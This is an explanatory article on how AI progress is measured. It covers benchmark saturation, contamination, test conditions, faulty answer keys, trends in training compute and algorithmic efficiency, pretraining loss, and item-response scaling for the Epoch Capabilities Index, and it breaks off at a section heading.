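ASOTA pools thousands of benchmarks because a single one can track progress for only a few years. At first even the best models answer only its easiest questions. Scores climb quickly once models reach the difficulty of most questions, then flatten when only the hardest and the faulty ones remain. The resulting S-shaped curve can make progress seem to accelerate in the middle and stall at the top, regardless of how fast the models are actually improving.

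### The S-shaped curve

The curve takes this shape even if models improve at a constant rate. In the following example, the natural logarithm of the odds of success rises by 1 every year.

| Year | Accuracy | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | – |
| 1 | 5% | 3 |
| 2 | 12% | 7 |
| 3 | 27% | 15 |
| 4 | 50% | 23 |
| 5 | 73% | 23 |
| 6 | 88% | 15 |
| 7 | 95% | 7 |
| 8 | 98% | 3 |

Someone who saw only the first four years of scores would conclude that progress had sped up about eightfold, while someone who saw only the last four would conclude that it had nearly stopped. How steeply scores rise in the middle also depends on the test. If all the questions are about equally hard, a model that can answer one can soon answer most of them, so the score rises quickly. If the questions range from school exercises to research problems, the same improvement in the models raises the score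 more gradually.

Scores on a benchmark can level off before they reach its ceiling. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top models score alike but still low. A stagnated benchmark may start to separate models again after a technical advance.

To measure saturation, they take the gap between the best score and the fifth best, *s*₁ − *s*₅, and divide it by its standard error (SE), which is the typical size of the chance variation in the gap:

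*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅)/SE

saturation index = exp(−*R*²)

The index runs from 0 to 1, and values of 0.7 or more count as high saturation. Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 reached that level. The share was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, a difference too small to be statistically reliable.

The count of 29 depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. A standard error normally shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of questions with its own square root, so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate the results. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with about 12,000 questions, the best score in early 2026 was 91.2% and the fifth best was 88.6%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The modified formula gives a standard error of 4.1 points and an index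 of 0.67, just short of high saturation. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.4 points and an index of almost zero, which would mean the test still clearly separates its leaders. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the usual formula for all 60 benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same one of five categories, although their order changed little. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that nearly half of the benchmarks have saturated.

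### Benchmark records up to 2022

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, by Ott and colleagues, is the widest survey of benchmark curves. It uses a July 2022 copy of Papers With Code, the same database as ASOTA, so it stops shortly before the release of ChatGPT. The copy held 3,765 benchmarks for 947 language and vision tasks, but only 51% of the benchmarks had results from three or more dates. Ott and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort 1,079 record curves from 654 benchmarks by shape.

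| Shape of the curve | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then a long halt | 378 | 35% |
| Little movement, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

A benchmark's record can stand still because the benchmark has saturated, because the technology has stopped improving, or because researchers have lost interest. The shape of the curve does not show which of these happened, so the 35% is not an estimate of the share of benchmarks that had saturated.

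The survey has some bearing on the idea that AI sped up in 2018. In language tasks, improvements on the previous record were modest until 2018, and the large ones clustered slightly in 2018 and 2019. Vision showed no such simple pattern. However, Ott and colleagues measured each improvement as a share of the benchmark's whole recorded rise:

*r* = (new record − previous record)/(best result − first result)

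These shares add up to 1 on every benchmark, so their average is 0.5 on a benchmark with only two improvements and 0.1 on one with ten. Young benchmarks tend to have few improvements, and researchers created many language benchmarks in 2018 and 2019, so large values of *r* could have clustered in those years even if models had improved steadily. Missing results can also inflate *r*, because they merge small steps into larger ones. After checking a random sample of 365 papers, Ott and colleagues estimated that the database contained only about a third of all record-setting results.

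How fast a benchmark record rises also depends on who tries to break it. Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021), in *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, traced about 2,000 results on 25 popular benchmarks to the research groups that produced them. Communities that spanned several institutions, combined universities with companies, and persevered set records more often. The European Commission's *AI research* (2021), a summary of the study, adds that communities with a technology giant such as Google, Microsoft or Facebook were more likely to succeed. A steep curve may therefore partly reflect how many well-funded groups chose that benchmark. The summary also warns that very quick progress can be a sign of overfitting, which means improving on the test more than on the skill it is meant to measure. The study covered only popular benchmarks, so its findings may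 not hold for the thousands that few people use.

### The Kiela chart

The chart that did so much to spread the idea of a take-off comes from Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*. It puts popular benchmarks on one scale, on which the first published result is −1 and human performance is 0. Contextual AI gives the formula for a score *X*:

(*X* − human score)/|first score − human score|

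The lines for older benchmarks take many years to reach zero, while those for newer ones rise almost vertically. Kiela and colleagues conclude that models once needed decades to match people on a benchmark and now routinely need only a few years.

The scale doesn't show how far scores on each benchmark had to rise. For example, people might score 90% on two tests while models gain five percentage points a year on both. If models start at 40% on the first test and 70% on the second, they need ten years to reach human level on the first and four on the second. Both lines start at −1, so the second looks two and a half times as steep, although models improve equally fast on both tests.

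Models' first scores on a benchmark depend on how hard its designers make it. Designers look for tasks just beyond what current models can do, because a benchmark is most useful when models do badly on it but might soon do better. For Adversarial NLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, people wrote examples to fool the models of the day. In 2026 Epoch AI went further with a benchmark of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Burnham, 2026) reports that all of them were still unsolved in August, so every model started at zero. If designers have become better at finding tasks just out of reach, new benchmarks will saturate sooner even at a constant pace of progress. If they have moved to much harder tasks, quick saturation is stronger evidence of fast progress than the chart suggests.

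"Human level" also means something different on each test. For ImageNet, it was the 5.1% top-5 error of one Stanford graduate student, who labelled 1,500 images after practising on 500, according to the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021). OpenAI compared a 2021 model with children aged nine to twelve on school mathematics problems. The children scored 60% and the model 55%, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*. For FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics benchmark, Epoch AI recruited about forty outstanding students and specialists and divided them into eight teams, each with internet access and four and a half hours to answer 23 questions. The model o4-mini beat the average team but not the combined score of all eight, according to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*.

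The choice of human baseline can change the date at which models overtake people. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the designers' own experts scored 65%, or 74% after discounting errors they later recognised. A summary of the 2026 AI Index by the blog Virtual Uncle gives a baseline of 81.2%. Model scores rose from 39% to 87.7% in about thirteen months, and at that average pace models would pass the highest baseline about four months after the lowest.

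The chart also had to end in 2021, so models had at most three years to reach human level on a benchmark published in 2018, while they could take two decades on one from the 1990s. Newer tests that will take longer are either missing from the chart or still below human level when it ends. Akhtar and colleagues still counted two demanding reasoning tests, ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, as unsaturated even though they had been in use for a long time.

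None of this fully explains the pattern. Models could also have mastered the older benchmarks within a year of publication, as they did with GLUE, but they didn't. The chart therefore supports the claim that models now master some new tests much sooner than before. It cannot show how much faster models improve, because the difficulty of the tests, the human baselines and developers' effort on each test also changed.

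Kiela and colleagues used the chart to argue that fixed benchmarks had become too easy to master, not to prove that models had humanlike ability. Models that scored above 90% on two standard tests of the same kind as Adversarial NLI scored no higher than 50% on its later rounds, where guessing among the three answers would give about 33%.

### Scores since 2018

Harder tests have appeared since then. SuperGLUE replaced GLUE in 2019, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. FrontierMath has several hundred unpublished problems, from undergraduate to research level. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers FrontierMath scores to the end of 2025. Later scores appear in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* and Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated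 it* (October 2026).

| Benchmark | Best scores | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 80.5% in October 2018; saturated within a year of its release | Kaliaperumal; Kiela and colleagues |
| SuperGLUE | Models above people on the leaderboard by April 2021 | Kiela and colleagues |
| MMLU | Over 90% by 2025 | *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* |
| GPQA | 39% in late 2023; 87.7% in December 2024; 93% by early 2026 | *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*; Virtual Uncle |
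| SWE-bench Verified | 49% in October 2024; 76.8% in November 2025; 97% in July 2026 | Kaliaperumal |
| FrontierMath | 2% before OpenAI's model o3 and 24% after it (December 2024); 40.7% at the end of 2025; 87% in June 2026; 94% by September 2026 | Epoch AI; The Decoder; Todd |

The 87% for FrontierMath is the score on the three easier tiers. The same model scored 88% on the fourth tier, which contains research-level problems, so by June 2026 that tier was no longer harder for the best model than the other three.

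Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) says that AI capability "is accelerating" and reports that performance on SWE-bench Verified rose from 60% to nearly 100% of a human baseline in one year. The leading models of late 2025 solved about 77% of the tasks, and in Kaliaperumal's record the rise over roughly the same period was 28 percentage points, not 40. One year's gain can't show acceleration unless it is compared with the previous year's, and the previous edition of the AI Index reported a gain of 67 points on SWE-bench. The two editions seem to use different scales, but their figures don't show that progress on this benchmark sped up.

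### Test questions in the training data

Scores from different years are comparable only if the test has stayed the same for the models that take it. Contamination violates this condition, because a model that has seen the questions or their solutions during training can answer from memory.

SWE-bench takes its tasks from public software projects. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment in which models had to identify the file containing a bug from only a description of the bug. They succeeded far more often for projects in the benchmark than for others, which suggests that they remembered those projects. The paper also cites estimates that leaked solutions and weak tests had inflated success rates severalfold.

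Contamination makes progress look faster if it grows over time, and it probably does as solutions to a public benchmark spread across the internet. If every model in a series had seen the same share of the questions, their scores would all be too high, but the trend might be nearly right. Keeping the questions secret should prevent contamination. Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were no less saturated than public ones, but their comparison included only four private benchmarks.

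### Training for the test's format

A developer can also train a model on material that resembles a test without using its questions. On the website Arena, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Stanford HAI reports an analysis in which training on more conversations from the site improved results on tests derived from it. In 2025 critics accused Meta of tuning special versions of its Llama 4 model to climb Arena's rankings, and Meta disputed the claims.

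The weak results on Adversarial NLI roughly show how much a model's score can depend on a familiar kind of question. They exaggerate the problem somewhat, because people wrote the new examples to fool models much like the ones tested. FrontierMath has a narrower format than its name suggests, since every answer must be a number or another object that a program can check. The post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that such problems require different skills from writing proofs. Training for a benchmark's format makes scores rise faster than the wider skill improves, mainly when developers first take the benchmark seriously.

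### Changes in tools and prompts

Slightly rewording a prompt moves scores on the original MMLU by 4 to 5%, according to Stanford HAI. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o differed by only 1% on that test, so a change of wording could have reversed their order. On MMLU-Pro, which is less sensitive to wording, the gap was 9%.

Larger changes in the test set-up matter more. OpenAI announced two FrontierMath scores for its o3-mini model, one of 10% or less and one of at least 25%. Epoch AI's own test gave 11%, according to a comment under *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*. The commenter did not know what produced the higher score, but suggested extra computing power, tools, supporting software or a majority vote among several answers. Test conditions can vary even within one organisation's series of scores. In January 2026 Epoch AI had to test GPT-5.2 Pro by hand through the ChatGPT website,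 according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*.

Better tools and prompts make models appear to improve faster than they do, although the tools are part of the progress for someone who wants to know what a complete system can accomplish. A change in testing has also made improvement look slower. Around 2020, testers stopped training language models on each benchmark's practice examples and began to show them only a few examples in the prompt, or none. This made the task harder, and Contextual AI found that scores on newer benchmarks rose slightly more slowly as a result.

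### More computing power for each answer

Reasoning models can work on a question for much longer than earlier models did, which raises the cost of each answer. Stanford HAI reports that on a test of using software tools, the version of xAI's Grok 4.1 that reasons before it answers scored 69.6%, and the version that doesn't scored 58.3%. A graph that compared the non-reasoning version from one year with the reasoning version from the next would show a gain of about 11 points even if nothing else had changed.

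Increasing the computing power used per answer makes progress look faster until developers reach the limit of what they will pay. This can create an apparent acceleration around the end of 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Whether that counts as an error depends on the question being asked, since models did become able to solve more problems, but at a higher cost.

### Wrong answer keys

Faulty questions usually make progress look slower, especially near the top of the scale. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a finding that 6.5% of MMLU's questions have errors in their official answers. A model that always gave the correct answer would score about 93.5%. If one model truly missed 7% of the questions and its successor missed 3.5%, their measured error rates would be about 13.5% and 10%, so the measured rate would fall by only about a quarter even though the real rate had halved.

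Published estimates of how common these faults are may not apply to whole benchmarks. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) gives rates of invalid questions from 2% to 42%, with the highest for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But the full report labels the chart behind these figures "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turned out to be faulty. If that is the meaning here, reviewers found 21 bad questions among the 50 most suspicious in GSM8K, and the 42% rate is weak evidence of how many other questions in the test are faulty.

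Correcting a benchmark can suddenly raise scores. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A new version, released on June 12, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). The changes affected 19 problems in the hardest tier, about two-fifths of the 48 on which Epoch AI had tested GPT-5.2 Pro in January. That model had set a record by solving 15 of the 48, or 31%. If none of the 19 faulty problems was solvable as written, the highest possible score was about 60%. The rise from 31% in January to 88% in June therefore overstates how much models improved.

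### How much the faults can change a measured speed-up

FrontierMath's three easier tiers had several of these faults at once, and their record shows how much the faults can matter. The table below gives the monthly rise in the natural log of the odds during 2025 and from the end of 2025 to mid-June 2026.

| Treatment of the record | 2025 | 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published scores, starting from o3's 24% | 0.06 | 0.41 | 6.4 |
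| Starting from o3-mini's 11% in Epoch AI's own test | 0.16 | 0.41 | 2.7 |
| The same, if a third of the problems were unsolvable before the correction | 0.19 | 0.26 | 1.4 |

Progress on FrontierMath may well have sped up in 2026, by a factor that could lie anywhere between about 1.4 and 2.7 on the assumptions used here. The published scores give a factor of more than six, but most of that difference disappears if the record starts from a test under Epoch AI's own conditions, which makes progress in 2025 look faster. Allowing for the faulty problems raises the score at the end of 2025 from 40.7% to about 61% and leaves much less improvement for 2026. This adjustment, shown in the last row, probably goes too far, because a model can sometimes match the official answer to a flawed problem. There may also have been a stronger model than o3-mini in early 2025 that Epoch AI had not yet tested.

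## Growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model, is easier to compare across time than benchmark scores because its unit stays the same and it has no maximum, while the difficulty of benchmarks changes from year to year. InfoQ (2022) traces the record of training compute back to Theseus, a maze-solving robot that Claude Shannon built in 1952. More compute has usually produced better models. Epoch AI estimates that larger scale accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the decade to 2024.

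Developers often leave the figure out of their papers, so researchers estimate it. One method counts the operations directly. For AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, the calculation in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* is:

1.2 million images × 90 passes × 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps × 2 × 3 ≈ 5 × 10^17 operations

The factor of 2 counts each multiplication and addition separately, and the factor of 3 allows for the extra work of correcting the network after each prediction. The other method multiplies the hardware's speed by the time it spent computing. AlexNet's developers used two graphics chips for five to six days, and each chip could perform 1.58 × 10^12 operations a second. If the chips did useful work a third of the time, the total is again about 5 × 10^17. OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three for recent models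 and a factor of ten for those before 2012. Errors of that size matter little because the quantity grows by a factor of hundreds of thousands.

### From a 3.4-month doubling to a six-month one

OpenAI's 2018 analysis covered about 15 systems, from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in 2017. Training compute rose 300,000-fold between those two systems in a little over five years. It doubled every 3.4 months, or grew more than tenfold a year. OpenAI later extended the record back to 1959 and found that training compute had doubled about every two years before 2012.

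The 3.4-month doubling time became widely known, but growth in the compute used to train the largest models had already slowed. GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much compute to train as AlphaGo Zero. At the earlier pace, it would have taken more than 500 times as much as AlphaGo Zero.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) gathers estimates of training compute for 123 notable systems and fits separate trends to different periods.

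| Period and models | Number of models | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010, all | 19 | 21.3 months | 17–29 months |
| 2010–2022, excluding the largest | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 months |
| September 2015–2022, the largest | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 months |

The paper rounds the first doubling time to 18 months in its conclusion and to 20 in its abstract, a small difference for an estimate based on 19 models over 58 years. The trend for the largest models begins in late 2015 with AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero. These models used 10 to 100 times as much compute as others of their time, probably because large companies had begun to pay for them. Sevilla and colleagues first picked them out by eye, then found a statistical threshold that selected the same models. They are not confident that these models form a separate group.

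Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a summary of the same work, reports that training compute doubled about every six months, based on about ten times as much data as OpenAI's estimate of 3.4 months. It concludes that many analyses based on OpenAI's figure overstated the pace by about a factor of two.

Most of the change came from adding the years after 2017, not from the larger sample. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to the years OpenAI had studied, the remaining 31 models gave a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's original estimate. The later years, fitted alone, give 4.5 months. The combined record gives 5.7 months, longer than either period, because the later trend line starts about 20 times lower than the earlier one ends. The earlier period ends with several enormous game-playing systems, while the later one begins with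 many smaller models. The estimated doubling time for AI training compute therefore depends a good deal on which models researchers include.

### The break around 2010 and the slowdown around 2018

Training compute grew about 1.5-fold a year until around 2010 and about fourfold a year afterwards. Sevilla and colleagues got almost the same result when they dated the change to 2012. They preferred 2010 because by then researchers were already training large networks on graphics chips and deep learning was making progress in speech recognition.

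There is no comparable speed-up in 2018. In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with three times as many estimates. Across all notable models, compute had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, and allowing the growth rate to change did not reliably improve the fit. Among frontier models, defined here as those in the top ten by compute when released, growth had slowed to about 4.2-fold a year from around 2018. Including this slowdown improved the fit in all 1,000 random resamplings of the data, although its size and date were less certain. If the data include AlphaGo Zero and a related program, the estimate of growth after the slowdown falls to 3.3-fold a year.

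Epoch AI suggests that before 2018, researchers ran experiments far smaller than the available hardware allowed, so they could scale up quickly with modest clusters of chips. Runs beyond about 10^22 operations needed large dedicated clusters, which took longer to build. Epoch AI has little confidence in this explanation, but it fits the stall between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3.

From June 2017 to May 2024, the compute used for notable language models grew about 9.5-fold a year, more than twice the rate for notable models as a whole. The leading language models started far behind the largest game-playing systems, and once they caught up, around mid-2020, their compute growth slowed to about fivefold a year. This catch-up may partly explain why AI seemed to take off around 2018 to people who followed language research. But it is weak evidence of an acceleration then, because Epoch AI had data on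 too few language models from before June 2017 to measure the earlier rate.

Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The 90% interval for annual growth is four- to sixfold. The estimate is almost the same as the one from 2024.

Most of this growth comes from higher spending. Training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 the performance of AI chips per dollar has risen about 1.5-fold a year. Multiplied together, these rates give growth of about 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured growth in compute. Chip performance per dollar now doubles about every 20 months, which is roughly how fast training compute doubled before 2010. Growth in training compute therefore seems to have sped up around 2010 because developers began to buy much more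 computing power, not because of a lasting change in how fast chips became cheaper.

Developers have also trained their models for longer. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and accounts for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. But training runs longer than about nine months are probably a poor use of money, because developers who start later can use better hardware and methods. On current trends, frontier models will reach that limit around 2027. Compute would then grow more slowly unless developers added chips faster.

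### Algorithmic efficiency before Ho and colleagues

A count of operations does not measure how well a developer uses them. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when a model needs less training compute to reach a given level of performance.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that by 2019, training a network to AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet took one forty-fourth of the compute AlexNet had used, or about 10^16 operations instead of 5 × 10^17. Efficiency had therefore doubled every 16 months, or grown about 1.7-fold a year.

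Over the same seven years, Moore's law would have made computation 11 times cheaper. Measured in doublings, algorithms contributed about 1.6 times as much as hardware. In older fields of computing, Grace found that they contributed only 50 to 100% as much. The comparison may overstate the contribution of algorithms, since ImageNet was among the most popular problems in AI. OpenAI, which published the study, limited its conclusion to tasks that had attracted heavy recent investment.

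In 2024 Epoch AI estimated how quickly algorithms for language models had improved. Its *Machine Learning Trends* summarises the gains as equivalent to doubling computing power every 5 to 14 months, which means the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year.

### How the newest estimate works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced the single test with a capability score, a number for general ability that they inferred from each model's results on many benchmarks. They assumed that a model's score *C* depends on its training compute *F* as follows:

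*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

The logarithm is natural. The parameter *k* is the gain in score from each unit of log compute, and *b* stands for the quality of the algorithms. A model with a higher *b* needs less compute to reach the same score.

Compute and algorithms have improved together, so simply comparing old and new models cannot separate their effects. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated *k* within three families of Meta's language models: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. Meta trained the models in each family the same way but with different amounts of compute, so *b* should be constant within a family. The average *k* was 0.168, which means that ten times as much compute raised the score by about 0.39.

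With *k* fixed, they could calculate *b* for every model from its score and its compute. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. For a model to reach the same score a year later, *k* log *F* can be lower by 0.297, so log *F* can be lower by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77. The compute needed therefore falls by a factor of

exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The result is very sensitive to *k*, because a smaller *k* both attributes more of the gain to algorithms and makes each point of that gain equivalent to more compute. Suppose the best score rises by 0.6 a year while compute grows fivefold, which adds 1.61 to log *F*. If *k* is 0.20, compute accounts for 0.32 of the gain and algorithms for the other 0.28, so the compute needed falls by a factor of exp(0.28/0.20), or about 4. If *k* is 0.12, compute accounts for only 0.19 and algorithms for 0.41, and the factor is exp(0.41/0.12), or about 30.

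The three LLaMA families differ by about this much. Their values of *k* are 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, which give estimates of five-, four- and twentyfold a year. Including the statistical uncertainty within each family widens the range to between 1, which would mean algorithms contributed nothing, and 50. Each *k* comes from only four models, all from one company. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the value for LLaMA 3.1, which produces the highest estimates, but found no strong reason to leave it out.

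The estimate also depends on the choice of models. The sixfold figure is based on the models with the highest scores, some of which scored high because they used large amounts of compute. When Ho and colleagues instead used the models with the highest *b*, they got about ninefold a year, with a range from 3 to 40.

The formula also assumes that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute at every scale, but experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the proportion varies with scale. And *b* includes every gain that does not come from training compute, such as those from better training data or a model's ability to reason for longer before answering.

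The annual estimates of 1.7 for image recognition, 1.8 to 5.3 for language models and 6 for the capability score are poor evidence of an acceleration, even though they rise. The image recognition estimate applies only to a fixed level of accuracy on a single vision test, while the capability score estimate covers gains that the image recognition estimate could not include. The range of 1 to 50 also contains all the other estimates.

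### OpenAI's pretraining loss

How well a language model predicts text is a more direct measure of what compute and algorithms achieve together. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the loss is also called log-perplexity.

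In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published figures for the company's models. The figures come from tests on a fixed snapshot of company code kept out of the training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
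| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to solve open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% |

The last column is exp(−loss), the geometric mean of the probabilities, assuming that OpenAI used natural logarithms.

Loss does not saturate the way test scores do. A benchmark usually marks an answer right or wrong, so a model can gain nothing more from a question it already gets right. Loss still falls when the model becomes more certain of a correct prediction. If the probability it gives the correct token rises from 90% to 99%, the loss on that token falls from 0.105 to 0.010. A large body of code also contains tokens of every level of difficulty, from closing brackets to names a programmer has just invented, so some of them still separate good models from better ones, and nobody has to write a harder test as models improve.

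Loss has a floor because nobody could predict all of a programmer's choices. Pachocki says OpenAI does not know where the floor is, and its position affects how large an improvement appears. The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 would have removed a third of the avoidable loss if the floor were 0.3, and nearly three-fifths if it were 0.6. Progress on this measure will seem to slow near the floor, although Pachocki expects each small reduction in loss to bring a larger gain in ability.

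The rate of improvement has been uneven. Loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and by a further 0.15 to the model that solved open problems. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary on OpenAI's plot, thezvi finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5.2 (late 2025), then a steep fall beginning with GPT-5.3. On that reading, most of the 0.15 drop came within about a year. OpenAI also describes a steep acceleration in 2026, which it attributes mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to AI's help with the research.

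The real difference between the two periods may be smaller. Thezvi points out that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the plot may not correct for this. A tokenizer that cuts the same text into 5% fewer tokens raises the loss per token by about 5%, even if the model predicts the text equally well. A model as good as GPT-4 would then score about 0.96 instead of 0.91, so a real improvement after GPT-4 could have looked like no change. The tokenizer change cannot explain the steep fall in 2026, which came much later. But thezvi also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and says OpenAI admits that the test set is small.

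The choice of text is another weakness. OpenAI warns that how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 predicted code was a poor guide to their abilities, because of their training data. If later models trained on a larger share of code, their loss on this test would fall faster than their loss on ordinary prose.

The only outside evidence comes from one model, Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, which uses the same tokenizer. Microsoft obtained OpenAI's test set and reported a loss of 0.819 for the model. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief still does not consider different companies' scores directly comparable, and that Google DeepMind researchers object that a low score does not prove accuracy.

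### Why faster inputs need not mean faster gains in ability

Ho and colleagues use a formula in which capability depends on the logarithm of compute. Fivefold annual growth in compute adds about 0.27 to the capability score each year (0.168 × ln 5), whether a training run starts at 10^20 operations or 10^26. To double that contribution, developers would have to increase compute 25-fold a year. Douglas and Verstyuk's exponent of 0.2 for computing power implies similarly weak returns. Compute can therefore grow very rapidly while capability improves at a steady pace.

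An abrupt change in compute's growth rate should still affect how fast the score rises. Around 2010, compute went from doubling every 20 months to doubling every six, which would more than triple its yearly contribution to the score if *k* stayed the same. But *k* comes from LLaMA models released in 2023 and 2024, and nobody can run the benchmarks behind the score on the systems of 1990.

Models can also improve faster without faster growth in training compute. Epoch AI reports that frontier scores on its index of many benchmarks have risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason. Training compute grew about fivefold a year throughout. Similarly, OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between 2023 and late 2025, while its models became much better at mathematics and programming. Reasoning before answering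 greatly improves a model's abilities but does not reduce pretraining loss.

GPT-5 is a clear example of capability rising while pretraining fell. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI gave it less pretraining than its predecessor, partly because it lacked the computing power to both scale up pretraining and run its models and experiments. Yet Ho and colleagues give GPT-5 a capability score of 2.65, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5, a gain equal to about a year of progress at the frontier.

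Total spending on compute is an even less direct measure of how fast AI is improving. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Such totals can include chips used to serve customers as well as chips used to train new models, so a company's spending can rise just because more people use its products.

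## Putting many benchmarks on one scale

The capability score that Ho and colleagues used to estimate algorithmic efficiency also measures progress directly. It is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI publishes and updates as new results come in. The index puts model ability and benchmark difficulty on the same scale, so it can track frontier models after any one benchmark saturates.

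### The formula

The method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took tests of different difficulty. Its central formula predicts a model's score on a benchmark:

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, in the same units. The slope α determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ turns any number into a share between 0 and 1:

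σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, since σ(0) = 0.5. A much weaker model should score close to 0%, and a much stronger one close to 100%. Under the formula, the natural log of the odds of success equals α(*C* − *D*), so a given gain in capability always multiplies the odds on a particular benchmark by the same factor.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the public index.

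| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model must gain about 35 capability points to raise its score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 to do so on ARC-AGI. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that would take two and a half years on WeirdML and eleven months on ARC-AGI. AI would therefore seem to be improving much faster to someone who followed only ARC-AGI than to someone who followed only WeirdML.

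### Comparing models that took different tests

Suppose an old model has a score only on an easy benchmark, a new model has one only on a hard benchmark, and a third model has scores on both. Assume for simplicity that both benchmarks have a slope of 1 and that the easy one has a difficulty of 0.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | – | 0 |
| Middle | 88% | 12% | 2 |
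| New | – | 73% | 5 |

The old model scores 50% on the easy test, so its capability equals the test's difficulty, 0. The middle model's odds of success on that test are about 7.3 to 1, and the natural log of 7.3 is about 2, so its capability is 2. Its log odds on the hard test are −2, so that test's difficulty is 2 units above the model's capability, at 4. The new model's log odds on the hard test are 1, so its capability is 5.

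The new model is therefore 5 units ahead of the old one, although they never took the same test. The formula also predicts that the old model would score about 2% on the hard test and the new model about 99% on the easy one.

The result depends on the slopes. If the hard test had a slope of 2, the middle model's 12% would put the test's difficulty at 3, and the new model's capability would be only 3.5. Working out which slope is right requires at least a second linking model. If that model scored 95% on the easy test, its capability would be about 3, and it should score 27% on the hard test if the slope is 1 and 50% if the slope is 2. The method therefore needs many models that have taken several of the same tests, and Ho and colleagues dropped every model with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

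### The scale's zero and unit

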